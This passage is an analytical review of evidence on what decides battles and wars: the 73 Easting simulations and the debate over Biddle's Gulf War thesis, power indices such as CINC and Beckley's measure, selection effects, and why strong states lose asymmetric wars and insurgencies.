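The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, helped reconstruct the battle in enough detail to rerun it on a computer. Its researchers interviewed the soldiers and collected recordings soon after the fighting. According to the Defense Media Network, they mapped every Iraqi wreck and retraced the route of every American vehicle. They then showed the soldiers a three-dimensional replay and corrected it based on the soldiers' comments.

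Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, transferred this record to Janus, an Army simulation that tracks each vehicle separately and leaves the result of each shot partly to chance. The American side had 28 tanks, 37 Bradleys and three artillery observers' vehicles, against 91 Iraqi tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. To imitate the storm, they limited ordinary sights to 400 metres, while thermal sights could reach 1,500 metres or more.

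The simulated losses, averaged over three runs, came close to the real ones. But the simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones fired 125, partly because the researchers had no data for the depleted-uranium shells used in the war. As with Lanchester's law at Iwo Jima, matching the total doesn't prove that the model has the causes right.

Biddle experimented with the same scenario by correcting one or both of two Iraqi errors, the poor positions and the lack of warning. He also took away the Americans' thermal sights, their air supremacy, or their tight formation. Air supremacy in these runs meant that many Iraqi crews were away from their vehicles unless someone warned them. It did not include bombing during the battle.

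| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy, as in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
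| Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy, but a straggling formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

Correcting one error hardly helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could still exploit the other. Correcting both raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50, more than 70 percent of the force, and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. In that run, the Iraqi tanks waited in deep holes with only the commander looking out, and drove up a ramp to fire once they saw a target. The thermal sights could not detect the hidden tanks at long range, so the fight began at a distance where both sides could see each other.

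The value of the thermal sights therefore varied greatly. Against Iraqis who had warning but sat behind piles of sand, the Americans lost 39 vehicles without the sights and about 2 with them. Against Iraqis who had warning and were well dug in, they lost almost 50 even with the sights. If each advantage added a fixed amount to American strength, the results wouldn't vary this much.

This is good evidence that the effects interact, at least within the model. But Janus gives every crew American standards of skill by default, so the simulated Iraqis who made neither error were far better soldiers than the real ones. Better holes and a working radio would not have made the real brigade as capable. The US Army ran its own version, in which the Iraqis dug in but couldn't hide their turrets, and the results were much closer to those for a defence with one error corrected.

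The simulated Americans also followed the routes of the real ones, however many vehicles they lost. McMaster told Biddle that he would have planned the same attack under the altered conditions, but a commander who had lost half his tanks might abandon his plan, stop and call for artillery. None of the runs in Biddle's article sent an American force without its technical advantages against an error-free defence, so they don't show how much those advantages still helped against such a defence.

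Christenson and Zirkle drew a different lesson from their own simulation runs. Turning the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack made little difference. When they gave the Iraqis thermal sights instead, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for each Iraqi one. With both changes, the Americans lost about 65 of 67 vehicles. They concluded that the American lead in sensors was a major cause of the outcome. In clear weather, which reduced that lead, losses were about even.

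These results fit Biddle's better than they first appear to. In both sets of runs, thermal sights helped a great deal against defenders whose vehicles were partly exposed. Christenson and Zirkle note that the later work with hidden Iraqi tanks gave results much more favourable to Iraq.

### The dispute over "Victory Misunderstood"

The article drew replies because much defence policy was based on the Gulf War. According to the Dupuy Institute, believers in technology and believers in training were each convinced that the war proved them right. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the later Bosnian and Kosovo campaigns reinforced the belief that the United States could achieve its goals largely from the air.

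Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered three sets of critics. By his account, the political scientist Daryl Press argued that either American skill or American technology alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi al Batin, Iraqi tanks had fired at M1A1s from close range and, Press argued, could not get through their armour, which suggested that technology was enough.

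Biddle replied that Burqan was mainly a defensive battle, and defenders had often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses. The Coalition's usual task, assaulting prepared positions, was much harder. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between four and 11 hits in total, yet they still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. A skilled defender would have sought such shots. Biddle seems to have the stronger argument about both battles, though two engagements can't settle much.

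Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Stephen Biddle had based his case on a simulation of one brief battle and neglected air power. They thought the Coalition won because it had a better picture of what was happening, which they called situation awareness. They argued that bombing had left the Iraqis blind and immobile, and that the units that survived to fight didn't affect the outcome.

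Biddle answered that the simulation takes up eight of the article's 40 pages, and that air power is one of the technologies whose effects it describes. He said the supposedly immobile Iraqis had moved about five divisions into the path of the American advance after the ground war began. He also argued that bombing could not have caused them to dig bad positions, since they had fought little better against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. He found situation awareness too vague to test, and pointed out that Iraqi attacks at Burqan and Khafji had surprised the Coalition, which won both times.

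Press doubted air power more than Biddle did. *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a blog post, summarises another of his articles, in which he argued that the bombing had not seriously weakened Iraqi movement, command, supply or morale. The post's writer calls Press's evidence inconclusive.

Thomas Keaney, the third critic, thought 73 Easting unrepresentative because the Iraqis had seldom massed for a defence of that size. Biddle answered that the brigade was part of a blocking force of at least 1,200 armoured vehicles on a front of more than 80 kilometres, and that the rest of that force fared no better. Keaney also argued that if the brigade had stopped the cavalry, the American divisions behind would have overrun it anyway. Biddle doubted that they could have done so with few losses, and added that his subject was American losses, not who won.

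Biddle complained that Press had replaced the question of why losses were so low with the easier one of why the war was one-sided. But the easier question is the relevant one for whether a capability edge decides who wins. Biddle agrees that the surprise in 1991 "was not that the Coalition would win". Better Iraqi soldiers would have inflicted much heavier losses on the Coalition, and might have tested American resolve, but nothing in the simulation shows that they would have kept Kuwait.

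Biddle also disagreed with Press, who thought that only the gap between the two sides' weapons mattered. Biddle thinks the absolute level of the weapons matters too, because a mistake that lost an army some ground in 1918 could destroy it in 1991. He suspects that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it with no more skill. Christenson and Zirkle's simulation run with Iraqi thermal sights suggests otherwise, but it isn't a fair test because it also gave the Iraqis competent gunners who were at their posts.

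Technology still mattered. In Biddle's simulation runs, the Americans lost 40 vehicles when they had neither thermal sights nor air supremacy and 2 when they had both, with the Iraqis making the same errors each time. The Gulf evidence supports the claim that a large edge brings victory with very few losses if opponents leave themselves open to it. Biddle suspected in 1996 that armies as unskilled as Iraq's were more common than some people assumed, though not common enough to make the Gulf War a model for future wars.

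## How often the stronger side wins wars between states

The better-equipped side won the Gulf War easily, but the technologically superior side won only eight of the 16 wars between 1956 and 1992 for which Biddle had data on technology. The stronger side does much better in other statistics, mainly because they use different definitions of strength.

### Technology: eight wins in 16 wars

In *The Future of Warfare Will Continue to Be Human*, Hickman (2020) uses this count to argue against relying too heavily on technology, including AI. Hickman, a US Air Force officer, wants the Pentagon to put at least as much effort into new tactics as into new weapons. He accepts that technology helps win wars, but calls a lead in it "nice to have". He also warns that exponential growth misleads observers because the latest few years always look like the start of a revolution, so an analyst in 1950 had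 as much reason to expect one as an analyst in 2020.

Hickman writes that technology has predicted victory no better than a coin toss since the dawn of the industrial age, but the count covers only 16 wars over 36 years, too few wars over too short a period to support that claim. If the better-equipped side really won 65 percent of the time, it would still win eight or fewer of 16 wars about one time in six. The result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent.

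The count also records only which side was ahead, so it treats a slight lead the same as an enormous one. It depends, too, on how Biddle decided which side was ahead, which Hickman doesn't explain. If Biddle used the age of the weapons, as his formal model does, a state that had just bought modern jets but had no spare parts or trained mechanics would rank above a neighbour with older jets.

Deciding who won can be just as hard. A reader commenting on the Dupuy Institute's article listed the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939 as a case where the stronger side failed. The Finns inflicted terrible losses, but they had to give up territory in the peace treaty. Anyone coding this war in a dataset with one column for the winner has to choose between a Soviet victory, a Finnish victory and a draw, and that choice affects the stronger side's win rate.

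### Gross resources: the CINC index

Most statistical research on power and war uses the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), which doesn't measure technology directly. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains that CINC combines a country's share of the world total on six measures into a score from 0 to 1. The table uses invented figures to show how two very different countries could get the same score.

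| Share of world total | Populous country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 2% |
| Urban population | 10% | 4% |
| Military personnel | 15% | 3% |
| Military spending | 3% | 25% |
| Energy consumption | 5% | 12% |
| Iron and steel production | 7% | 14% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |

Both countries score 0.10 on CINC, so by that measure they are evenly matched. But the rich country spends about 40 times as much on each soldier, so its army would probably have far better equipment and more time to train. The equal scores would not reflect these advantages.

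Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio of two states' CINC scores, the usual way to compare them, predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. These disputes include threats and displays of force as well as wars.

They then used machine learning on the same data to learn how each of the six components relates to the outcomes of past disputes, rather than averaging them. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates the probability that one country would beat another. It predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the CINC ratio did. When they substituted it for the old measure in 18 earlier analyses by other researchers, the analyses usually fitted the data better.

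CINC therefore fails partly because of how it combines its six components, so its failure doesn't show that material strength is irrelevant. The new score's improvement may still be modest in absolute terms. If the old ratio removed 1 percent of the error in guessing, a score ten times better would remove 10 percent. The new score also takes its weights from past disputes, and none of the components records software or computing power, so it can't measure how much a lead in AI would add.

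According to the textbook chapter, rival measures of power correlate strongly, so choosing one over another is unlikely to change most research very much. That is compatible with Carroll and Kenkel's result. Any sensible measure will rank the United States above Panama, but the measures give different rankings for pairs like the two countries in the table, where one has more people and the other has more money.

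A country also can't always use its resources where the war is. *Deficiency of Disparity* examines power transition theory, which explains rivalry between rising and leading states, usually by comparing their CINC scores or gross domestic product (GDP). According to the article, the theory explains competition in general but is poor at predicting particular conflicts. Its cases suggest that doctrine, readiness, geopolitical constraints and the ability to send forces far from home matter more. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, for example, Russia was by far the larger power, but the armies fought in Manchuria, at the far end of a single railway line from European Russia.

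### Better measures of strength

In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed measuring a country's power by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person. GDP reflects how many resources a country has, and GDP per person gives a rough idea of how efficiently it uses them.

In 1850, Britain's GDP was about half of India's, but its income per person was about four times as high. Beckley's measure multiplies the two. If India scores 2 for GDP and 1 for income per person, its product is 2. Britain then scores 1 and 4, for a product of 4. Britain ranks ahead on Beckley's measure but behind on GDP alone, and the first ranking fits the fact that Britain was conquering India.

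The product equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have equal output, the one with more people scores lower. In CINC, extra people raise the score. The rationale for the product is that a large, poor population consumes most of what it produces and leaves less for an army.

With this measure, Beckley found that the weaker side won only about 20 to 30 percent of disputes and wars. Mark Souva later built an index from the weapons states own. It correctly identified the winner in about 80 percent of two-sided wars, compared with 75 percent for military spending and 69 percent for Beckley's measure.

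These three figures differ only slightly, and there haven't been many wars between states. In a set of 60 wars, five percentage points would be three wars, so it would be rash to conclude that counting weapons is better than counting money. But all three measures do much better than 50 percent, which is good evidence for the modest version of the claim, that strength raises the odds of winning.

The stronger side's record in wars is weaker evidence about a capability edge in particular, because an arsenal can be strong by being large or by being modern, and a defence budget pays for both. Biddle's count isolates technology but covers only 16 wars, while the better-performing measures mix technology with quantity. None of these measures shows how often the side with better weapons wins when the sides are otherwise equal.

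### What predicts success in battle

The outcome of a war also depends on allies and on how much each side will endure, so battles are a more direct test of how well armies fight. *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Biddle and Long, 2004) used 381 battles fought since 1900, from the Russo-Japanese War to the 1982 Lebanon war.

A private research group had compiled the records for the US Army. In 1984, Army historians checked 159 entries in the first version and found 67 percent of them wrong. The Army then revised the data twice. Biddle and Long removed duplicate battles, checked 33 entries against official histories, and corrected six that were off by at least a fifth. Because some records had gaps, their main analysis covered 223 battles.

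Biddle and Long measured outcomes by the loss-exchange ratio, which they calculated as the number of casualties the defender inflicts for each one it suffers. They chose this measure because it is often unclear who won. When Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal in 1973, the Israelis ended up surrounding one of Egypt's armies, but President Sadat's standing in the Arab world rose.

They began with the factors earlier scholars had stressed: the two sides' troop numbers, how democratic each country was, and how many tanks, guns and ground-attack aircraft took part. Together these explained 4 percent of the variation in the ratio (on a logarithmic scale). They then added three traits of the countries involved.

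| Trait | How Biddle and Long measured it |
|---|---|
| Human capital | Years of primary and secondary schooling per person |
| Civil-military relations | Number of coups in the five years before the war |
| Culture | The country's most common religion |

The share of variation explained rose to 42 percent. Attackers from better-schooled countries lost fewer soldiers for each defender they killed, and attackers from countries with more recent coups than their opponents lost more. Biddle and Long suggest that illiterate mechanics have trouble keeping complicated engines running. They also suggest that a ruler who fears a coup may purge able officers or stop commanders of neighbouring units from talking to each other, both of which make it harder to fight a foreign army.

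Democracy seemed to help an army when the analysis included only material factors. When it also included the other traits, democratic countries did slightly worse than one would expect. The apparent benefit came from the schooling, political stability and culture that often accompany democracy.

Most of the jump to 42 percent came from culture. Without the religious categories, the other factors explained only 8 percent. But the two most influential categories cover very few armies. One covers American battles against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and the other covers Israeli battles against Arab forces between 1948 and 1982. Biddle and Long warn that something else about these countries may explain the results. It might be safer to say that the American and Israeli armies did unusually well against those opponents, for reasons that can't be identified from the data.

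In this analysis, Biddle and Long divided the total number of tanks on both sides by the total number of troops. The result shows whether a battle involved a lot of armour, but not which side had more or better armour. The records contained no makes, models or performance figures. The analysis is therefore not evidence against the importance of technology, although it is sometimes taken that way.

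### Economic development as a rival explanation

Beckley answered Biddle and Long in 2010, using their data. He pointed out that well-schooled, stable, Western countries also tend to be rich, and added income per person to their analysis. Richer sides consistently outfought poorer ones soldier for soldier. With income included, schooling no longer predicted results, and neither did the two religious categories that had mattered most. Recent coups still predicted worse results, as did democracy.

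The link between wealth and fighting power held up without the pairs of countries that had the widest income gaps. It also held when the analysis included only one battle a month between the same opponents, so that one long campaign couldn't dominate the results. The same link appeared in a separate dataset of whole wars between two countries, which left out coalition wars such as the two world wars.

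Money spent on the army was a poor substitute for a developed economy. When Beckley included the full set of factors, spending per soldier no longer predicted results, but income per person still did. In the mid-1930s, for example, Fascist Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but it had under 3 percent of the world's manufacturing. It entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft.

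Beckley thinks wealth improves both a country's military equipment and its skill, and the two are hard to separate. Engines in the Soviet T-62 tank reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its tanks in storage and brought them out for exercises once or twice a year, which left crews with little practice. In this case poor technology led to poor skill, so it would be misleading to treat the two as competing explanations.

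For the same reason, Beckley's result doesn't refute Biddle's theory. Wealth might help an army mostly through better weapons or mostly through soldiers who can learn the modern system, and income per person would look equally important either way. Biddle and Long had no direct data on tactics and regarded national traits as the deeper causes of how armies fight, while Beckley proposes wealth as the deeper cause.

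His finding matters for anyone who expects AI to spread military power cheaply. A poor state might buy an advanced AI system, as it once bought jets, and then lack the engineers, electricity and officers to use it well. But the historical record can't settle this, because an AI system, unlike an imported jet, might supply some of the missing engineering and planning itself.

### Why numbers may not show up in casualty ratios

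Biddle and Long found that troop numbers didn't predict loss-exchange ratios. Beckley objects that there was little reason to expect them to, because the ratio measures quality, or how much each soldier achieves. Countries with huge populations often rely on quantity because they lack quality.

Suppose 100,000 soldiers attack 20,000 and lose three soldiers for every defender they kill. If both sides fight to the end, the attackers lose 60,000 soldiers, wipe out the defenders, and hold the ground with the 40,000 they have left. They win because they had more soldiers, but an analyst who looked only at the loss ratio would conclude that numbers hadn't helped.

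The objection is incomplete, though, because in some theories numbers do affect the ratio. Under Lanchester's square law, if 300 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the finish, the larger side loses only about 17, a ratio of nearly six to one in its favour. Under the linear law, in which both sides fire blindly, the ratio doesn't depend on numbers. Biddle and Long's result is therefore evidence against the square law, as the poor fit at Kursk was, but not against the belief that bigger armies tend to win.

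Studies by Michael Desch and by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt found a larger role for material superiority. As Biddle and Long acknowledge, these studies used an earlier version of the same battle records, with victory or defeat as the outcome. The change of outcome may not fully explain the different findings, because the studies also included more than 200 battles from before 1900 and relied on subjective ratings of factors such as morale.

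Random errors in the records make real effects harder to detect, but they don't usually create false ones. Biddle and Long use this point to defend the effects they found, and accept that it weakens their negative results. The finding that troop numbers made no difference is a negative result, so the same caution applies to it.

### Disputes that never become wars

All these win rates are also subject to the selection effect because they leave out states that gave way without a war.

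Imagine 100 disputes, each between a stronger and a weaker state. In 80 of them, the weaker state has no offsetting advantage and would lose a war 95 percent of the time, so it gives way. In the other 20, the weaker state has an advantage such as mountains or greater resolve. Those states fight, and they win half the time.

| | Disputes | Wars fought | Stronger side's wins in wars fought | Stronger side's wins if all had fought |
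|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side has no offsetting advantage | 80 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Weaker side has an offsetting advantage | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 10 | 86 |

A historian who studied only the wars would find that the stronger side won 10 of the 20. In the other 80 disputes, it got its way without fighting, so they don't appear in the war record. If all 100 disputes had led to war, the stronger side would have won 86.

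Now suppose the stronger states gain a further lead in technology, so that only five weaker states still think it worth fighting. If those five also win half the time, the stronger side's win rate in wars stays at 50 percent, even though its lead has become more decisive. Its success rate if all 100 disputes led to war would rise to about 93 percent.

This makes the threshold version of the claim harder to test. If the stronger side's success rate stays flat as the gap widens, that may only be because the weaker side gave in without a war in the most unequal disputes. A fair test would have to include disputes settled without fighting, but even dispute records leave out demands that weak states accept at once or prevent by complying in advance.

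There is some evidence that unequal pairs of countries fight less often. *The Balance of Power and War* analyses pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 and finds that those with a wider gap in their CINC scores were less likely to have a conflict, after allowing for distance, shared borders, major-power status and the time since their last conflict. In the same data, the stronger country was more likely to start a conflict. Both findings could be true, since stronger states may start most conflicts even if very unequal pairs seldom fight. But the predicted changes in the risk of conflict were negligible, so this is not evidence for a selection effect nearly as large as the one in the example. CINC is also a poor measure of strength, which could hide a larger effect.

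Selection can also work in the other direction. Some scholars of democracy argue that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, because voters punish failure. If strong states in general attack only when they expect to win, their record in war will overstate how much strength helps. In the example, some stronger states would back down from the 20 hard cases and fight only the easier ones.

Both effects require governments to judge the balance of power roughly correctly, and they often don't. Beckley argues that most wars begin with false optimism, since at least one side must have been wrong about its chances. In 1991, Iraq chose to fight a coalition that destroyed its army while suffering almost no losses. Opponents have no reason to give way to a lead they can't see. States display tanks on parade, but they could keep an advanced AI system in a data centre and reveal little about what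 it can do. Rivals might then fight wars they would have avoided if they had known more.

### What the coin-toss comparison means

Biddle and Hickman both use the coin toss comparison, but for different measures. Biddle says that the gross resources scholars usually count predict outcomes no better than a coin flip, while Hickman's comparison is about technology and rests on the 16 wars. Carroll and Kenkel's work supports Biddle's criticism as it applies to the CINC ratio, but Beckley's and Souva's results show that other measures of material strength do much better.

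If the second finding held up in a larger sample, it would mean that knowing which side had better weapons doesn't help to pick the winner among wars that states fought. That could be true even if better weapons help. Suppose they raise a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but the states that have them usually fight far from home over things their opponents care about more, which lowers their chance by the same amount. Their overall record would be even, but they would lose much more often if they gave up the weapons.

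Height is similarly a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players, because a short player needs some exceptional talent to be in the league at all. Height still helps in basketball, and a team of average-sized amateurs would not have an even chance against professionals. In the same way, a weak state deciding whether to resist can't take 50 percent as its own chance of winning, because that figure comes from states that had some reason to fight.

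## How often strong states lose to weak opponents, and the explanations offered

The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of 197 wars since 1800 in which it faced a far stronger opponent, and it won more often over time, according to Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). This change helps to test explanations for the upsets, because a factor that was equally present in 1850 and 1950 can't account for the change.

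### How Arreguín-Toft measures strength

Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by its number of troops. He then halves the stronger side's product, because a strong state usually has commitments elsewhere. If the result is still at least five times the weaker side's product, he counts the war as asymmetric. In 1965, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Even after halving, the American figure was about 50 times the North Vietnamese one.

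The threshold before halving is ten to one, which is less lopsided than it sounds. A country reaches it with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent. The measure also ignores weapons, training and money, so it captures superior numbers rather than a capability edge.

This leads to some odd results. The list records the Second Opium War of 1856–60 as a failure for the strong side, presumably because China had far more people and soldiers than Britain and France. It also records the Six-Day War as a failure for the strong side, because Israel defeated a larger group of Arab states. Such wars count as victories for the weak, but they are better evidence that a smaller, higher-quality force can beat a larger one.

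Arreguín-Toft's appendix gives the result of each war. Grouping the wars by the year they began shows how the strong side's record declined.

| War began | Wars with a recorded result | Strong side won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 28 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 63 | 81% |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 21 | 48% |

Unusual cases don't explain the decline in the strong side's share of victories. Five of the strong side's failures were Chinese wars against European powers or Japan, and four were wars between Israel and its neighbours. Without those nine wars, the share still falls from 88 percent to 51 percent.

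The figures exaggerate how often strong states suffered outright defeat. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong side, so he treats the Korean War, which ended roughly where it began, the same as France's loss of Algeria.

### Similar and opposite strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that strong states lose when they choose the wrong strategy for their opponent. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will. Weak sides pursue an indirect strategy through guerrilla warfare, avoiding battle while wearing the opponent down. Strong sides do so through what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians, putting them in camps, or continuing to bomb a country after learning that the bombing has little military value.

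| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side attacks enemy forces | Strong side should win | Weak side should win |
| Strong side uses barbarism | Weak side should win | Strong side should win |

An army built for battle should beat a weaker one that meets it in battle. Guerrillas avoid battle, so the war drags on. Bombing a country with conventional defences also takes time and often stiffens resistance, as German bombing did in Britain. But guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people to feed them, and a sufficiently ruthless opponent can destroy both. Russia took almost 30 years to defeat the Murids of the Caucasus, and succeeded only after cutting down most of Chechnya's forests.

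The strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach and lost 63 percent of those in which they took opposite ones. Wars with opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others. Arreguín-Toft thinks strong states lose because of this delay. Leaders who promised a quick victory over a tiny opponent have to escalate or look incompetent, and either way people at home start wanting the war to end.

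The figure of 63 percent comes from only 22 wars, and classifying an army's strategy takes judgement. Arreguín-Toft treats the Vietnam War as a case of opposite approaches in his text but lists it under similar approaches in his appendix. An army's strategy may also depend on how the war is going. If armies turn to barbarism when they are already losing, for example, barbarism will look less effective than it is.

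He explains the trend by arguing that after 1945 the great powers copied Germany's fast armoured attacks, while rebels in Algeria, Cuba and elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches did become more common, rising from 5.9 percent of asymmetric wars in 1800–1849 to 22.2 percent in 1950–1998.

But this increase is too small to explain the decline. If the strong side's win rate had been 76 percent in wars with similar approaches and 37 percent in the rest throughout the period, the new mix would have lowered its overall win rate from about 74 percent to 67 percent. It actually fell from 88 percent to 48 percent. The strong side also did worse when the approaches were similar, winning 28 of 30 such wars before 1850 and 18 of 30 after 1950. Something besides the mix of approaches must also have changed, though strategy may well help to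 decide individual wars.

### Insurgencies and mechanised armies

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 percent of those before the First World War and 40 percent of those after it. Other states' win rate fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. The spread of guerrilla warfare can't explain these declines, because the study included only wars against guerrillas.

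They count a state as winning only if it destroyed the insurgency or made no political concessions. When Colombia persuaded the M-19 guerrillas to disarm and become a political party, they recorded a draw, and draws count as failures in these win rates. Draws have become more common since the 1960s, so part of the decline in win rates reflects compromise rather than defeat. Records of early revolts are patchy, especially where a state wiped out the rebels and their society. But those missing cases were victories for the state, so including them would make the decline steeper.

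Lyall and Wilson attribute strong states' defeats by weak opponents to changes in the strong states' armies. Until the First World War, most armies got their food from the places where they fought, by buying, demanding or stealing it. This was often brutal, but it forced soldiers to deal with local people, and they learned the languages, the feuds and who might help them.

A mechanised army needs fuel and spare parts from home. Many of its soldiers drive or repair vehicles, so fewer walk through villages, and the army usually lives on large, isolated bases. It therefore can't easily tell insurgents from everyone else, a problem that Lyall and Wilson call information starvation. If soldiers punish the innocent as often as the guilty, staying out of the insurgency no longer keeps anyone safe, and joining it may look like the better choice.

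Their statistics give this some support. Among wars after 1917, they estimate that the most mechanised armies, with at most 108 soldiers per armoured vehicle, were about half as likely to win as the least mechanised, with more than 834. The pattern held within individual decades, so it wasn't just because later armies had more vehicles and also lost more. But the estimate is very uncertain, with the reduction in the chance of winning ranging from 7 to 89 percent. The ranges for some other factors include reductions of more than 100 percent, which are impossible, so all these estimates are rough.

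States that used more than 25 helicopters won only 4 of 32 insurgencies after 1945, while the others won 41 of 103. But governments may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly, which would make helicopters look harmful even if they helped. The other states also won only 40 percent of the time, about half the rate before the First World War, so machines can explain at most part of the decline.

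The vehicle figures may also not reflect the force that fought the guerrillas. Lyall and Wilson counted the vehicles in a state's whole army the year before the war, but an army can leave its tanks in barracks and send infantry.

### Two American divisions in Iraq

Lyall and Wilson studied how information starvation works by comparing two divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers, while the 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle, usually an unarmoured Humvee, for every 68.

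The 101st Airborne Division sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The task force that included the 4th Infantry Division was much larger, with 35,000 soldiers, but sent out only 169 a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said it was impossible to make eye contact at 20 or 30 miles an hour. By January 2004, Iraqis were giving the 101st about 370 tips a week, up from none the previous May.

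In Iraq, the 101st Airborne Division arrested an average of 11 people a day and the 4th Infantry Division arrested 33. The Army's inspector general concluded that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers couldn't work out who mattered. The 101st faced about five attacks a day, compared with an average of about 25 for American divisions in Iraq, and the 4th had the highest known rate of any of them. A river divided the small city of Sharqat between the two divisions, and its mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over both halves.

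These are large differences, but the divisions differed in more than their vehicles. The 4th was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, while the 101st had Kurdish areas where many people were glad Saddam was gone. The commanders also made different choices. David Petraeus, who led the 101st, set up formal links with tribal leaders and a telephone line for tips, which a division with more tanks could also have done. Much of the evidence comes from the 101st's own records and interviews with 25 soldiers and marines, and Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive.

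The 101st Airborne Division's gains in Mosul, the largest city in its area, didn't last. In November 2004, several months after a much smaller force replaced the division, insurgents overran most of the city's police stations.

Patrolling on foot was also more dangerous. The 101st lost 84 soldiers during its tour and the 4th lost 34. If Lyall and Wilson are right, the armour that protects soldiers in battle can make it harder for them to control a country afterwards, and removing it would mean more deaths, which voters at home may not accept.

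### Unequal resolve

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributes such defeats mainly to voters in the stronger country. Guerrillas in Vietnam or Algeria couldn't invade the United States or France. They were fighting for their country's future, while their opponents could lose and carry on much as before. Mack calls such a war total for the guerrillas and limited for the stronger country.

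A government fighting a limited war has to weigh it against its other priorities. People who would accept higher taxes and conscription to stop an invasion are less willing to accept them for a distant war, and soldiers are less willing to die in one. At the peak of the fighting in Vietnam, under a quarter of 1 percent of the American population was there. The United States had many more people and weapons, but domestic politics kept it from using them.

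Guerrillas can exploit this by avoiding outright defeat. If the occupier spreads out its troops to control territory, small groups of them become easy targets. If it concentrates them, it leaves territory unguarded. It can solve both problems by sending more troops, but that increases opposition at home. Mack thinks the guerrillas can therefore win politically even when the fighting is a stalemate or goes against them.

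France's experience in Indochina shows that the main change was in something other than raw strength. According to Mack, France held the region for more than 60 years with a locally based army of 15,000, but lost even though it had nearly 200,000 soldiers there by 1954.

Arreguín-Toft objects that unequal resolve can't explain the trend, because Mack derives resolve from the gap in power and every war on Arreguín-Toft's list meets the same criterion for that gap. Arreguín-Toft also notes that strong states often care a great deal about small wars. Britain, for example, fought the Boers because it thought control of the sea route to India was at stake.

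These are good objections to the idea that the gap in power determines each side's resolve. But resolve could have changed for other reasons, such as the spread of nationalism. Lyall and Wilson found that foreign occupiers did no worse than other states before 1918 but much worse afterwards, which fits the nationalism explanation.

Mack's account still doesn't fully explain these defeats, because states other than the great powers did at least as badly after the First World War. Many of them were governments fighting rebels at home, with their own survival at stake. The account better explains why France left Algeria than why a government would lose its own capital.

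### Democratic limits on brutality

The political scientist Gil Merom attributes democracies' weak resolve to their voters. As Lyall and Wilson summarise his argument, educated middle-class voters won't tolerate the casualties or moral compromises needed to defeat an insurgency, while an autocrat can ignore such objections. This would explain the trend if the spread of democracy stopped states from using methods that had worked in the nineteenth century.

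The evidence that democracies do worse against insurgencies is mixed at best. Lyall and Wilson found no effect of democracy across the whole period they studied. They found that more democratic states did somewhat worse after 1945, but found no clear disadvantage for stable democracies. Yuri Zhukov studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely to succeed, although the importance of regime type depended on how strictly he defined success.

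Support for a war can also erode within a dictatorship. Mack pointed to Portugal, which banned public opposition while fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. He argued that members of its ruling elite still disagreed about whether the wars were worth fighting. In the spring of 1974, after he had finished the article, officers overthrew the regime, and Portugal soon gave up its colonies.

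Brutality doesn't reliably secure control. French troops used torture to destroy the rebel network in Algiers in 1957. By Arreguín-Toft's account, the torture strengthened both opposition to the war among the French and resistance in Algeria, and France gave up the country within about five years. He concludes that barbarism can defeat guerrillas militarily but always backfires if the aim is lasting political control. "Always" is too strong, since Russia also used brutality in the Caucasus and kept the region after 1859.

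### War aims and outside support

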